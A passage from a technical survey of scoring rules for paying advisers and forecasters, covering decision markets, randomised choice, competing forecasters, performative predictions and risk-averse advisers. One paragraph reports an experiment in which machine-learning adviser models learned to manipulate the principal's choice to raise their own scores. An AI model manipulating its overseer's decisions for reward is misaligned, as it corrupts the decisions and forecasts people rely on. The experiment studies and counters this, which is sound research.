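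| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The adviser earns the most by recommending the better act and reporting its true mean, 0.6. Overstating the mean as 0.8 lowers his expected pay by 0.02. Recommending the worse act lowers it by 0.10, even if he reports that act's mean truthfully. In general, if he reports m for an act with true mean μ, his expected pay is μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2. The first term depends on which act he recommends, and the second on how accurate his forecast is.

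An adviser who reports 0.6 receives 0.42 if the result is the best possible and owes 0.18 if it is the worst. Adding a fixed fee of 0.5 would ensure that he never owes money. If 1 stands for 10,000, the honest adviser expects 1,800 plus the 5,000 fee, and overstating the mean costs him 200.

When the project can only succeed or fail, this rule is a small repair to the quadratic one. Double the payment, add 1, and it becomes

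1 − (y − m)² + y,

which is the quadratic rule plus a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus changes the curve from 1 − p + p² to 1 + p², which never falls between 0 and 1. A bonus for rain gave a weather forecaster no reason to change his report, but this adviser influences the outcome, and the bonus is what makes him recommend the right action.

The same repair does not work when results can lie between 0 and 1, because the formula then contains −y², which makes the payment nonlinear in y. The adviser still reports the mean truthfully, but his expected payment is then the mean minus the variance, plus 1, so he will give up some of the principal's expected utility to get a steadier result.

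Whether f(m) = m works depends on where the principal sets zero on the scale of results. The slope is negative for any action with a negative mean, so an adviser whose options all have negative means may earn the most by recommending the worst one. If the mean is zero, his pay does not depend on the result. The principal can avoid both problems by measuring results from a point below the worst possible one, or by giving the adviser a minimum share k large enough to keep k + m positive, which makes the payment (k + m)y − m²/2.

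### Selling shares at a rising price

Oesterheld and Conitzer give several equivalent descriptions of these rules, and the most intuitive is a sale of shares. A share pays its owner 1 for each unit of utility that the principal obtains. She offers the adviser shares in very small pieces, and the price rises as he buys. Under the rule f(m) = m, the price per share equals the number of shares he already holds, so it is 0 for the first piece and 0.3 once he holds 0.3 of a share.

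The adviser recommends the better act, so a whole share is worth 0.6 to him, and he buys until the price reaches 0.6. He then owns 0.6 of a share, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. He paid an average price of 0.3 per share, or 0.18 in total, so his expected profit is 0.18, as in the table. To overstate the mean as 0.8, he would have to buy another 0.2 of a share at prices between 0.6 and 0.8, which would cost 0.14 and be worth only 0.12.

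The point at which the adviser stops buying shares reveals the mean, and the shares he already holds give him a reason to recommend the best act. The price list must be the same for every act. If shares in a concert by an obscure band were cheaper, he might recommend the band because of the lower price.

The fixed share from the previous section is the special case in which f is constant, so the principal gives the adviser some shares and offers no more for sale. Chen and colleagues recommend paying a percentage of the profit as a simple and useful arrangement. It secures the recommendation, but the adviser's payment does not depend on the mean he reports.

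She can also sell shares in a block. If she gives him one share and offers a second for 0.5, she learns from his answer only whether he expects the project to earn more than 0.5. Selling many shares at prices close to 0.5 makes him careful about means in that range. This helps if, for example, her bank will lend for another project only when she can show that this one should earn more than 0.5. The number of shares on sale at each price plays the same role as the weight on each decision threshold in the previous section.

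If she might cancel the concert after a low forecast, cancelling is one of her actions, so the adviser must be able to recommend it and receive the same kind of share in its result. If he is paid only when the concert goes ahead, he has a reason to overstate its prospects.

The principal may also learn something relevant before she books, such as whether a rival festival will take place that weekend. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's general version, the adviser recommends an act for each case and also forecasts how likely each case is. He can't influence whether the rival festival happens, so she can reward that forecast with the Brier score or any other strictly proper rule. To tie his pay to the results as well, she sells him shares that each pay in only one of the cases. If he thinks the rival festival has a 25% chance of happening, and expects 0.4 from the act he recommends for that case,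 a share that pays only in that case is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to him.

### The two-outcome case and other preferences

Othman and Sandholm studied the problem in 2010 for projects that can only succeed or fail. In their model, an adviser reports a probability of success for every option, and the principal takes the option with the highest one. They found rules under which she always takes the option he thinks best, and he reports its probability honestly. They called such rules quasi-strictly proper, because he may still misreport the probabilities of the options she rejects.

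With two outcomes, the probability of success determines the whole distribution, so an adviser who reports the expected utility has also reported the distribution. The restriction to expected utility matters only when there are three or more outcomes.

Othman and Sandholm characterised the differentiable rules by two conditions. Success must pay more than failure at every reported probability of success p, and the success and failure payments must change with p in the ratio (p − 1)/p. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that these conditions omit a third requirement, that the gap between the two payments must not shrink as p rises. For example, if success pays 2 − p + p²/2 and failure pays p²/2, both conditions hold, but the gap is 2 − p, which shrinks as p rises. If the adviser's best option succeeds with probability 0.6, an honest report brings him 1.02 in expectation, the lowest of any report,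 while a report of 0 brings 1.20 and a report of 1 brings 1.10.

Chen and colleagues extend the two-outcome result to principals who do not simply maximise expected utility. Such a principal might, for instance, rank probability distributions by how predictable the outcome is. They show that some payment will make the adviser recommend the principal's favourite action when a convex function represents the principal's ranking, and only then (given a technical condition on the function's slopes).

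This again follows from the tangent picture, in which the adviser's maximum expected pay is always a convex function of the distribution. He can share the principal's ranking only if some convex function fits it. Conversely, if a convex function fits her ranking, she can make him share it by paying him according to the function's tangents.

Some reasonable preferences fail this test. Suppose she has one scholarship and two equally deserving students, and would rather toss a coin than choose either. A convex function's value at a mixture is never higher than the larger of its values at the two parts, so no payment based on the outcome can give the adviser a strict reason to recommend the coin toss.

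Expected utility only just passes the test, because it is linear in the probabilities and so its graph is flat. Chen and colleagues show that if the principal's ranking fits a strictly convex function, she can elicit the full forecast along with the recommendation. One such function is the sum of the squared probabilities, whose tangents give the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. This rule is therefore the right payment for a principal who wants the most predictable outcome, whatever it is. Similarly, the payment y − (y − m)² suits a principal who wants a high mean and a low variance.

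### What the principal gives up

An exactly proper rule gives the adviser no incentive to forecast anything accurately except the expected utility. This matters less for the decision itself, because he still considers the utility of each outcome when he picks an act. If a large loss would bankrupt the principal, she can give that outcome a very low utility. But she may also want to know the probability of that loss so she can buy insurance, and the rule gives him no reason to estimate it accurately. She could ask a second adviser who has no say in the decision. The next section covers methods of this kind.

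The adviser also cannot profit from failure. F never falls as the mean rises, so an adviser who honestly reports that the best available act is worth 0.4 expects less pay than one who honestly reports 0.6. He can't improve his pay by lying, but he would prefer clients with good prospects. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that no adviser in a group may bet against the project by selling its shares short.

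The payment also can't reflect how much difference the advice made. Suppose one adviser persuades the principal to replace a disastrous booking with an act worth 0.6, while another confirms a plan that was already worth 0.6. Both expect the same payment. The principal would like to pay for the improvement, but she never sees what the disastrous booking would have earned. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for useful information is to base the number of shares, or a fixed payment, on how much she would have paid beforehand to know what the adviser knows.

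The principal must also be able to measure her utility after the event, and profit may be the wrong measure. Suppose she is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of profit in thousands. An act that is certain to earn 64,000 gives her a utility of 8. An act that is equally likely to earn 0 or 144,000 gives her 6 on average, although its expected profit is higher, at 72,000. An adviser with a share of the profit recommends the second act, while one paid in proportion to the square root recommends the first. (This assumes that the adviser himself is risk-neutral; a later section deals with shareholders who are not.)

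The principal can grade the outcome that happens instead of assigning a utility to every possible outcome in advance. But the adviser's pay rises with her grade, so she can save money by calling a good concert a poor one. If he expects this, his shares are worth less to him, and he will recommend the act that leaves her the least room to understate its success. Audited accounts would prevent that, but only for the part of her utility that appears in them. If she also cares about the concert's reputation but pays only on profit, he will recommend the act that makes the most money.

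## Getting forecasts for every option: random choice, several advisers and markets

The adviser in the previous section recommends one act and forecasts only its expected utility. A principal may want forecasts for every act, because she has to show her board how the rejected ones would probably have done or because she wants to combine what many people know about each. But nobody can check a forecast about an act she didn't book, so she needs some other way to get honest forecasts for those acts.

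### A market for each option

The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets" for this purpose in 1999. The principal opens a prediction market for each option, in which traders bet on how it would turn out if she took it. When the markets close, she takes the option with the best forecast. The bets on that option pay out according to what happens, and she cancels the bets on the other options.

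A scoring rule can run each market. The market displays a probability, and any trader may replace it with another. He later receives the score of his own number minus the score of the number he replaced. The principal's total bill is therefore the score of the last number minus the score of the first, however many people trade. If the market opens at 0.5 and uses the quadratic rule, she never pays more than 0.25. When the forecast can't affect the outcome, someone who trades only once does best by moving the number to his own belief. (Someone who can trade again later may gain by misleading the others first.)

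Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the price from r₀ to r when the true chance is p expects to gain (r₀ − p)² − (r − p)². Suppose market prices put the chance of making a profit at 0.6 for act A and 0.9 for act B. A trader knows that the price for A is correct but that the true chance for B is 0.5.

| Price he leaves for A | Price he leaves for B | Act the principal books | His expected gain |
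|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.1479 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | B | 0.16 |

If he lowers B to its correct price of 0.5, the principal books A and cancels his bet on B, so he earns nothing. If he lowers B only to 0.61, she still books B, the worse act, and he expects to earn 0.16 − 0.0121 = 0.1479. He could earn slightly more by pricing B correctly and lowering A to 0.49, but another trader might then restore A to 0.6, leaving him with an expected loss of 0.0121. Moving B to 0.61 avoids that risk, because if the principal books A, she cancels his bet. Another trader who knows the true chances earns nothing by lowering B to 0.5, so the wrong price may remain.

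The share-based rules of the previous section don't fix this. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss an example by Othman and Sandholm that pays twice my − m²/2, a rule that keeps a single adviser honest. The market correctly prices A at 0.8 but prices B at 0.3, when B's true chance of success is 0.75. A trader who raises B to 0.81 gets the principal to choose B and expects to gain 0.199. The rule is the quadratic rule plus a bonus for success, as the previous section showed. In a market, the bonus appears in both the trader's score and the score he replaces, so it cancels. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule allows some manipulation of this kind if the principal always chooses the option with the best forecast.

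Chen and Kash consider partial remedies. A trader who is sure that others will correct the prices whatever he does cannot influence the choice, so an ordinary proper rule gives him a reason to report honestly. The last traders cannot be sure of this. The principal could also pick a trader at random once a day and pay him his whole score instead of the difference. This gives him a reason to correct a wrong price, but each offer adds to her possible losses.

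### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, fix the traders' incentives by having the principal choose at random. Once the markets close, she gives every option some chance, usually a large one for the favourite, and draws one. She divides all scores on that option by its chance of being drawn. For example, she draws an option with a chance of 0.01 about one time in a hundred, but then pays a hundred times the usual score. On average, each trader gets what he would have got if she had tested every forecast. He can't gain by making an option more likely to be drawn, because its scores shrink in the same proportion.

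In the example, the trader who corrects B to 0.5 now expects to earn 0.16, however likely B then is to be chosen. Moving B to 0.61 still earns him only 0.1479 on average, and lowering A to 0.49 now costs him 0.0121.

The decision-maker must give every option a positive chance of being chosen if honesty is to be strictly best for every trader. Suppose she never chooses option C, and two traders disagree only about C. Any given report then has the same expected score for both traders. If the first trader's honest report is strictly best for him, the same report is strictly best for the second trader, even though it misstates his beliefs about C.

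Choosing at random isn't enough if the scores aren't scaled correctly. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal picks each of two options in proportion to its predicted chance of success, and uses a scoring rule that is strictly proper for a single adviser under this method of choosing. When the market prices are correct, at 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who agrees with them still expects to gain 0.005 by changing both to 0.75. The prices then no longer show which option is better.

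The scaling makes payments very uneven. If three options have chances of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 of being drawn, the principal multiplies scores on the first by about 1.02 and scores on the other two by 100. Suppose each market opens at 0.5 and one unit of score is worth £1,000. A trader who raises the forecast for one of the rare options to 0.8 would lose £390 in an ordinary market if that option failed. Here he loses £39,000 if the principal draws the option and it fails. The principal would have to collect large deposits to be sure that traders could pay.

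The most she could have to pay rises from 0.25 units to 25. Chen and colleagues also start from her budget and work out the smallest chance she can afford to give each option. With a budget of 25 units, she can safely give each option a chance of 0.01 and add the remaining 0.97 to the favourite, which gives the same three chances as before. Her average payment doesn't depend on how small these chances are.

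She also has to accept a worse option now and then. If the three acts have expected profits of £60,000, £40,000 and nothing, the draw costs her £800 on average. That may be worth paying for three honest forecasts, but the draw would be far too risky if one of the options could bankrupt her or get someone killed.

It is also doubtful whether she can keep her promise. When she draws act B, she has just read forecasts that A is better, and only her promise stops her from booking A. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager hiring a software developer, and say that taking the slower candidate after such a draw is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect her to ignore unwelcome draws, they expect her to test only the favourite, and the original manipulation becomes profitable again. She could give a third party the power to make the draw and sign the booking. The promise is easiest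 to believe from someone who makes many small decisions of the same kind and can tolerate a few mistakes. Hudson adds that the decision-maker may not know the exact probabilities with which she chooses, and without them she can't scale the scores.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the random choice to markets where people trade securities instead of reporting probabilities. However, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes using market-like mechanisms for real decisions as a hard problem in general.

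### Several advisers and one decision

A principal who won't choose at random can consult several advisers, but the limits from the previous section still apply to each of them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, each adviser has a private piece of evidence, and all of them agree on what each combination of evidence would imply. The principal wants honest reports to lead her to the best option given everything the advisers know. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with the other advisers' reports held fixed, each adviser's pay must be a proper decision scoring rule applied to his own report. She can therefore again reward him only for the recommendation and its expected utility. This result assumes that his evidence could still support any option and any forecast, whatever the others have reported.

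In one such procedure, each adviser reports his evidence and says which act he would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might have. The principal looks up the recommendations that fit the actual reports, takes a majority vote and pays every adviser in shares. No adviser can gain by lying if the others are honest.

In a prediction market, a trader who thinks a price is too high can bet against it by selling short. The theorem rules out short selling when the principal uses the forecasts to make a decision, because an adviser who has sold half a share short gains 0.1 if the principal books an act worth 0.4 instead of one worth 0.6. A pessimistic adviser can express that view only by buying fewer shares than an optimist would.

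The theorem also means that she must pay for useless information, because, as with a single adviser, the payment can't reflect how much difference the advice made. Under the rule my − m²/2, an adviser who merely confirms that her plan is worth 0.6 expects 0.18. Ten such advisers expect 1.8 in total, three times what the plan is worth. She can scale down the payments, but then each adviser also has less reason to be honest. A market, including one with random choice, pays nothing to a trader who agrees with the price. If she doesn't randomise, she can adapt the remedy from the previous section by setting each adviser's number of shares according to how much his evidence would add to that of the others, so that an adviser who would add nothing is paid nothing.

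The theorem does not apply to an adviser who has no influence on the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which one adviser sometimes knows the best act for certain. When he does, the principal follows his advice and can safely use the Brier score to pay a second adviser for a full forecast of the result.

She can also create this situation by dividing the work between two advisers. The first recommends an act and receives a share. The second then forecasts the outcome of that act and receives a quadratic score. The advisers don't need the same information, but the second one's information comes too late to improve the choice. If he instead forecasts all the acts before the first adviser recommends one, he has a reason to make the predictable acts look good.

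### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson has two advisers forecast every option and pays each his own accuracy score minus the other's on the option that the principal takes, so the payments sum to zero. If she picks an option that is easy to forecast, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference stays at zero, so neither adviser can profit by steering her towards it.

The method also needs a rule for disagreements. The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option with the highest forecast. Suppose both advisers know that A's chance is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. If one adviser claims 0.9 for B, she picks B, and he expects to lose 0.16 to his honest rival. If he instead claims 0.4 for A, she believes the rival's 0.6 and picks A, and he expects to lose 0.04. If she believed the less favourable forecast instead, she would pick B, and he would lose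 nothing by lying about A.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither adviser could do better by changing only his own report, the principal takes the best option and both advisers forecast its full distribution honestly. The result holds for any consistent ranking of distributions, including one held by the principal in the previous section, who would rather toss a coin than choose between two students. Hudson also shows that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this if it treats all advisers, options and outcomes alike.

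The advisers may still misreport an option that she rejects, but not by much. If one of them gives B a chance of 0.1, his rival can claim 0.61, get B chosen and win 0.1479. The trader in the decision market won the same amount, but from a price that nobody had a reason to correct. Here the adviser who made the wrong forecast pays it, so he has a reason to avoid the error. With these numbers, only forecasts for B between 0.4 and 0.6 are safe from this attack.

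That argument depends on the two advisers having the same information. Suppose one knows both true chances, while the other is right about A but thinks that B's chance is 0.1. The better-informed adviser will claim 0.61 for B and win the same 0.1479, and the principal will book the worse act. Hudson's theorems assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and he names relaxing that assumption as the next theoretical step. For now, the method suits advisers who work from the same data better than it suits a market, where people trade because they know different things.

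Competition also reduces the harm from random choice, because the principal can restrict the draw to options she would be willing to take. Both advisers then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of these options, and she never has to promise to take a disastrous one.

Hudson tested the method on a small simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using machine-learning models as advisers. The training procedure let a model raise its score by influencing the principal's choice. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to do this, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, her results kept improving, and training with these scores also removed the manipulation from models that had already learned it. The competing forecasts came from a single model, so the experiment provides little evidence about advisers who know different things.

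Separating recommendation from forecasting also gives the principal the best act and a full forecast of its outcome, and it works when the advisers have different information. Hudson points out in favour of competition that a share requires the principal to specify her utility, which is often hard. But with a share she only has to grade the outcome that happens, while under competition she has to compare whole distributions over possible outcomes, which may be harder still. Competition also rewards advisers for finding acts whose forecasts look good to her, and these are not always the acts she would be happiest with afterwards. Competition has its clearest advantage when the principal doesn't maximise expected utility, because then no share can represent her preferences.

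### Forecasts that change the event

So far a forecast has affected the outcome only by changing which option the principal takes. Some forecasts, called performative, affect the outcome directly. Suppose she publishes a probability r that the concert will sell out, and a higher r encourages more people to buy tickets. If the chance of selling out is then 0.6 + r/4, only a forecast of 0.8 is correct.

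Under the quadratic rule, the adviser's expected payment for this correct forecast is 0.84. He does better by reporting 0.95, which raises the chance of selling out to about 0.84 and his expected payment to 0.851. Exaggerating makes his forecast less accurate, but it also makes the event more predictable, and the rule pays more for both accuracy and predictability.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it is correct once made, and shows that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, it finds rules that bring the best reports as close to a fixed point as the principal likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event. It proves that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

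The curve G from the first section shows how such a rule can work. The adviser's best report, r, overstates the chance by G′(r)/G″(r) times the strength of his influence, which is 1/4 here. For the quadratic rule, a report of 0.95 is too high by 0.45 × 1/4, or about 0.11. For the curve e²⁵ʳ, the ratio is always 1/25, so the error falls to 0.01. But this curve is hardly practical, because it bends about three million times as sharply at 0.8 as at 0.2, which leaves an adviser whose honest forecast is near 0.2 with almost nothing at stake.

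Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulating yes-or-no events. In a model with audits, he constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose distancing that prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases then rise. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a conditional forecast, such as "few cases with distancing, many without", stays correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the cases. Conditioning on the act doesn't help with the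 concert forecast, because people will read the forecast and buy tickets whichever act the principal books.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the adviser may again earn more by reporting a different one that steers the principal towards a predictable option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. They offer two remedies, each with an extra condition.

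One approach pays the adviser a share of the result plus a small accuracy bonus. The bonus in the previous section, for example, could tempt him to recommend an act up to 5,000 worse than the best. If the principal knows that the expected profits of any two acts differ by more than 5,000, that bonus can't change the adviser's recommendation, and he will honestly forecast the whole distribution for the recommended act. Oesterheld and Conitzer's impossibility result doesn't apply, because it concerns rules that must work however close the acts' expected profits are.

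The other remedy pays the adviser only for accuracy and removes the reward for predictability. Under the quadratic rule, his expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², and only the second term measures his error. A single result can't separate the two terms, but repeated results can. If a fraction p̂ of n independent trials succeed, Boeken and colleagues charge him

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

which equals (r − p)² on average. An honest adviser then expects to pay nothing on any option, so he has no reason to prefer a predictable one. The principal needs at least two results for each option she scores, so the method suits a touring show better than a merger. The adviser can also still lie for free about options that she never tries, and he has no stake in whether she picks a good one. On the other hand, she doesn't have to know the probabilities with which she chooses, as she does when she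 scales scores.

All these payments also require the principal to record the outcome independently of the forecast. An adviser who writes persuasively may influence whoever decides whether the concert counted as a success. *Beyond Self-Resolution* calculates that if an adviser's report can shift the probability of the recorded result by ε, and payments range over L, his incentive to be honest can fall by as much as 2Lε. Under the quadratic rule, L is 1 and shading a forecast by 0.1 lowers his expected payment by 0.01. If he can shift the probability of the recorded result by one percentage point, his incentive may fall by up to 0.02, which is enough to make the shading worthwhile.

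## Paying people who dislike risk or misweigh probabilities

A risk-averse adviser may misreport to make his pay steadier. How far he misreports depends on how he values money.

Suppose an adviser values an amount of money x at √x, so each extra pound is worth less to him than the one before. He believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and the principal pays him by the quadratic rule, 1 − (y − r)². An honest report pays him 0.96 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. A report of 0.74 pays him 0.93 if it rains and 0.45 if it stays dry. The lower report reduces his average pay from 0.84 to 0.836 but raises his average utility from 0.904 to 0.907, which is about as high as he can get.

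Under any smooth proper rule, the odds he states equal the odds he believes, multiplied by the value to him of an extra pound if it rains and divided by its value if it stays dry. Under the quadratic rule, he earns more if the more likely outcome occurs. An extra pound is worth less to him in that case, so his report moves towards 0.5. The decision scoring rule my − m²/2 always pays more for success than for failure, so it lowers his report instead, which in the share sale means he stops buying too early. If he expects a project to succeed with probability 0.6, and the principal adds a fixed fee of 0.5, he will report about 0.5.

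Disliking risk can also change which act the adviser recommends. Suppose one act is certain to earn the principal 36, and another is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing. If the adviser received all the earnings, his utility would be √36 = 6 from the first act and 5 on average from the second. He would therefore recommend the first, although the second earns 14 more on average. A smaller share reduces both utilities in the same proportion, so he makes the same choice.

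### When the principal knows how the adviser values money

If the principal knows the adviser's utility function, she can pay him the amount of money whose utility equals his score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) credits this method to Winkler in 1969. A year later, Winkler and Murphy showed how curved utility distorts reports under the quadratic rule. For the adviser who values x at √x, she pays the square of his score. After an honest report of 0.8, he receives 0.92 if it rains and 0.13 if it stays dry. His utility then equals his score, so he does best by reporting honestly. If she instead pays him in proportion to the square of her result, he values the sure 36 at 36 and the gamble at 50, so he recommends the gamble.

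This remedy does harm if she is wrong about his utility function. A risk-neutral adviser who receives the square of his score will report 0.8 when he believes 0.6, and will claim to be certain whenever his belief is above two thirds. If he receives the square of her result, he will prefer an even chance of 100 or nothing to a sure 60. She can't just ask him how much he dislikes risk, because he earns more from the same score if he says he doesn't mind it.

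*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) develops the method for one family of preferences, in which the adviser values an amount z at −e^(−θz) and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Adding the same sum to every outcome never changes his choices. A fixed cost therefore lowers what any gamble is worth to him in money by exactly that cost, so it is easy to calculate how much he would spend on information.

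This adviser wants the average of e^(−θs) to be as small as possible, where s is his payment. On a graph of that average against his belief, each report gives a straight line, and he picks the lowest one. The lower edge of these lines is a concave curve, which never bends upward. Call it C. Liu and Saona prove that a rule for a yes-or-no event keeps him honest exactly when it has the form

s(r, y) = −(1/θ)·ln[C(r) + C′(r)·(y − r)]

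for some positive concave C, where C′(r) is the slope at r. The square brackets contain the tangent construction from the first section, turned upside down, and the logarithm converts the result back into money.

A designer can obtain such a rule from any proper score R between 0 and 1 by paying

−(1/θ)·ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))·R],

which also lies between 0 and 1. With θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, an adviser who believes 0.8 would report 0.74 under the plain quadratic rule, just like the adviser with √x. The converted rule pays 0.94 and 0.29 for an honest report, instead of 0.96 and 0.36, and he has no reason to shade it. The value of θ depends on the unit of money, so if the principal doubles the largest payment, she must also double θ.

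If the principal doesn't know θ, she might look for a rule that works for every θ. Liu and Saona show that, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, only two kinds of rule do this. One ignores the report. The other, like the zero-one rule, pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the adviser reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. An adviser with a very large θ considers only the worse of his two possible payments, so that payment must be the same for every report. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, and he must switch between them at a belief of one half. The principal then learns only which outcome he thinks is more likely.

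### The strongest incentive to find out

Liu and Saona also ask which rule gives the adviser the strongest reason to pay for evidence when all payments must lie between 0 and 1. (A later section covers the cost of information for risk-neutral advisers.) Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, and an assessment would move his probability of success to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. Under the zero-one rule, a risk-neutral adviser would pay up to 0.25 for the assessment. An adviser with θ = ln 2 would pay up to 0.263, because the assessment also makes his pay less uncertain. But as θ grows without limit, the most he would pay approaches zero, because he may still receive nothing after seeing the assessment.

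The best rule has a curve C shaped like an inverted V, with its peak at the prior, the belief he holds before he sees any evidence. It depends only on the prior and θ. The principal therefore doesn't need to know how informative the evidence will be. If the prior p is at most one half, the rule works as follows:

- A report below p earns 1 if the event doesn't happen and 0 if it does.
- A report above p earns 1 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the adviser receives the converted value of a score of (1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

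The radar image in the second section moved a belief from 0.2 to either 0, with probability 0.6, or 0.5, with probability 0.4. For θ = ln 2, a report above 0.2 now pays 1 if it rains and 0.68 if it stays dry, and the adviser would pay up to 0.19 for the image.

The principal must choose carefully which risk-neutral rule to convert. The score behind this payment includes a bonus of 0.75 for dry weather, whatever the report. A risk-neutral adviser would pay up to 0.15 for the image with or without the bonus. But if the principal removes the bonus before converting the score, the adviser with θ = ln 2 will pay only 0.13. He may then face an even gamble between 1 and 0 after seeing the image, whereas with the bonus he always receives at least 0.68.

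With more than two outcomes, the best rule lets the adviser choose from a menu of bets, and the designer has only one number left to set. But under the inverted V, all reports on the same side of the prior earn the same, so the principal doesn't learn the adviser's exact belief. Liu and Saona leave the corresponding problem for strictly proper rules to future work.

### Small payments and later corrections

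According to Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* (lecture slides, updated March 2026), Savage suggested dealing with an unknown dislike of risk by either paying in probabilities or making the payments small. Most people's utility is close to a straight line over small sums.

In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert prove a version of the first suggestion for advisers with the exponential preferences above. The principal chooses a continuous, strictly proper rule, the largest θ she thinks possible and the largest misreport she will tolerate. She can then shrink the payments by a factor that keeps every misreport within that tolerance whatever the adviser believes.

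To prove this, they show that an adviser who believes p and receives γ times the usual score chooses the report r that minimises

γ·G(r) + (1/θ)·D(r, p).

Here G is the rule's convex curve, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the report is from the belief. With belief and report exchanged, D gives the loss under the logarithmic rule. He chooses a compromise between his true belief and the report where G is lowest, which is 0.5 for the quadratic rule. Shrinking γ moves his report closer to his belief. With θ = ln 2 and a belief of 0.8, he reports 0.741 at full payments and 0.793 when payments are cut to a tenth.

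The drawback is that shading a forecast by 0.1 now costs a risk-neutral adviser 0.001 instead of 0.01, so he has less reason to be careful. The payments must also be small compared with the rest of the adviser's money. If the adviser whose utility is √x has no other money, he reports 0.74 however much the principal shrinks his pay. If he already has 1,000 and would own the whole result, his utility is √1,036 = 32.19 from the sure 36 and 32.39 on average from the gamble, so he recommends the right act.

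Another approach is to accept distorted reports and correct them, as Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) proposed. The principal first asks for forecasts of events whose probabilities everyone knows, such as draws from an urn of known composition, and pays by the quadratic rule. If the adviser reports 0.74 whenever the true chance is 0.8, she later reads his 0.74 as a belief of 0.8. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, object that the first stage takes time and that people may treat risk differently in the two stages. The method also can't correct a recommendation. If the adviser names the act that earns a sure 36, the principal can't tell from his answer that a better one exists.

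### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage's second suggestion was to use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. The principal can then ignore the adviser's utility function. Healy traces the idea from Savage's 1971 paper back to C. Smith in 1961 and Savage's own 1954 book. Roth and Malouf used it in bargaining experiments in 1979, and Allen applied it to forecasts of a yes-or-no event in 1987. Hossain and Okui generalised it and called it the binarized scoring rule.

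The adviser reports r, and the principal later observes y. She then draws a number K at random between 0 and 1, and he wins the prize if his squared error, (y − r)², is less than K. He therefore wins with probability 1 − (y − r)², which is his quadratic score. If winning has utility A for him and losing has utility B, his expected utility is

B + (A − B) × (his overall chance of winning).

He does best by making his chance of winning the better prize as large as possible, whatever the shape of his utility function. If he believes the probability of rain is 0.8, an honest report gives him a 96% chance of winning it if it rains and a 36% chance if it stays dry, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.74 lowers his overall chance to 83.6%.

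The same payment corrects the adviser's recommendation. The principal gives him a 1% chance of the prize for each unit she earns, up to 100. The sure 36 then gives him a 0.36 chance of the prize. The gamble gives him either the prize for certain or nothing, with equal probability, so his overall chance is 0.5 and he recommends the gamble. The decision scoring rule my − m²/2 plus a fixed fee of 0.5 always lies between 0 and 1, so she can also pay it as a chance of the prize.

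Liu and Saona's conversion pays the adviser a sure amount equal to what his lottery ticket would be worth to him. The next table compares the payments for the adviser who values x at √x and believes the probability is 0.8, with a prize of 1. The last two columns assume that he reports honestly.

| Form of payment | His best report | Average cost to the principal | Sure sum of equal value to him |
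|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score in money | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Square of the score in money | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Score as a chance of the prize | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A principal who knows the agent's utility function saves 0.08 on average by paying him money instead of a lottery ticket that he values equally. The lottery ticket also exposes him to more risk than the plain score does, so she would have to raise the prize to about 1.17 to leave him as well off as the plain score does.

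The score must have an upper and a lower limit because it determines a probability. This rules out using the full logarithmic rule or a share in profits that might be arbitrarily large. Hossain and Okui show that, for a forecast of an average, the principal can sometimes cut off large errors safely, for example when the adviser's beliefs are symmetric around the average and the cut-off is high enough. The method also fails if the adviser has a personal stake in the outcome, which the next section covers.

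It also assumes that he treats a belief of 0.8 in getting a 96% chance, and 0.2 in getting a 36% chance, as equivalent to a plain 84% chance. Healy calls this "subjective-objective reduction" and shows that anyone who stays honest under every rescaled version of the quadratic lottery payment must combine probabilities in this way.

A price list assumes less about the adviser's preferences. He sees 100 rows, and row n offers a choice between the prize if it rains and an n% chance of the prize. He names the row at which he would switch from the first option to the second. The principal then draws one row at random and gives him the option his answer selects for that row. If he misstates his switching point, his answer selects the option he likes less in some rows. The method therefore only requires that he prefer a list that gives him the better option in every row.

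If he believes p and switches at r, his overall chance of winning, ignoring rounding, is

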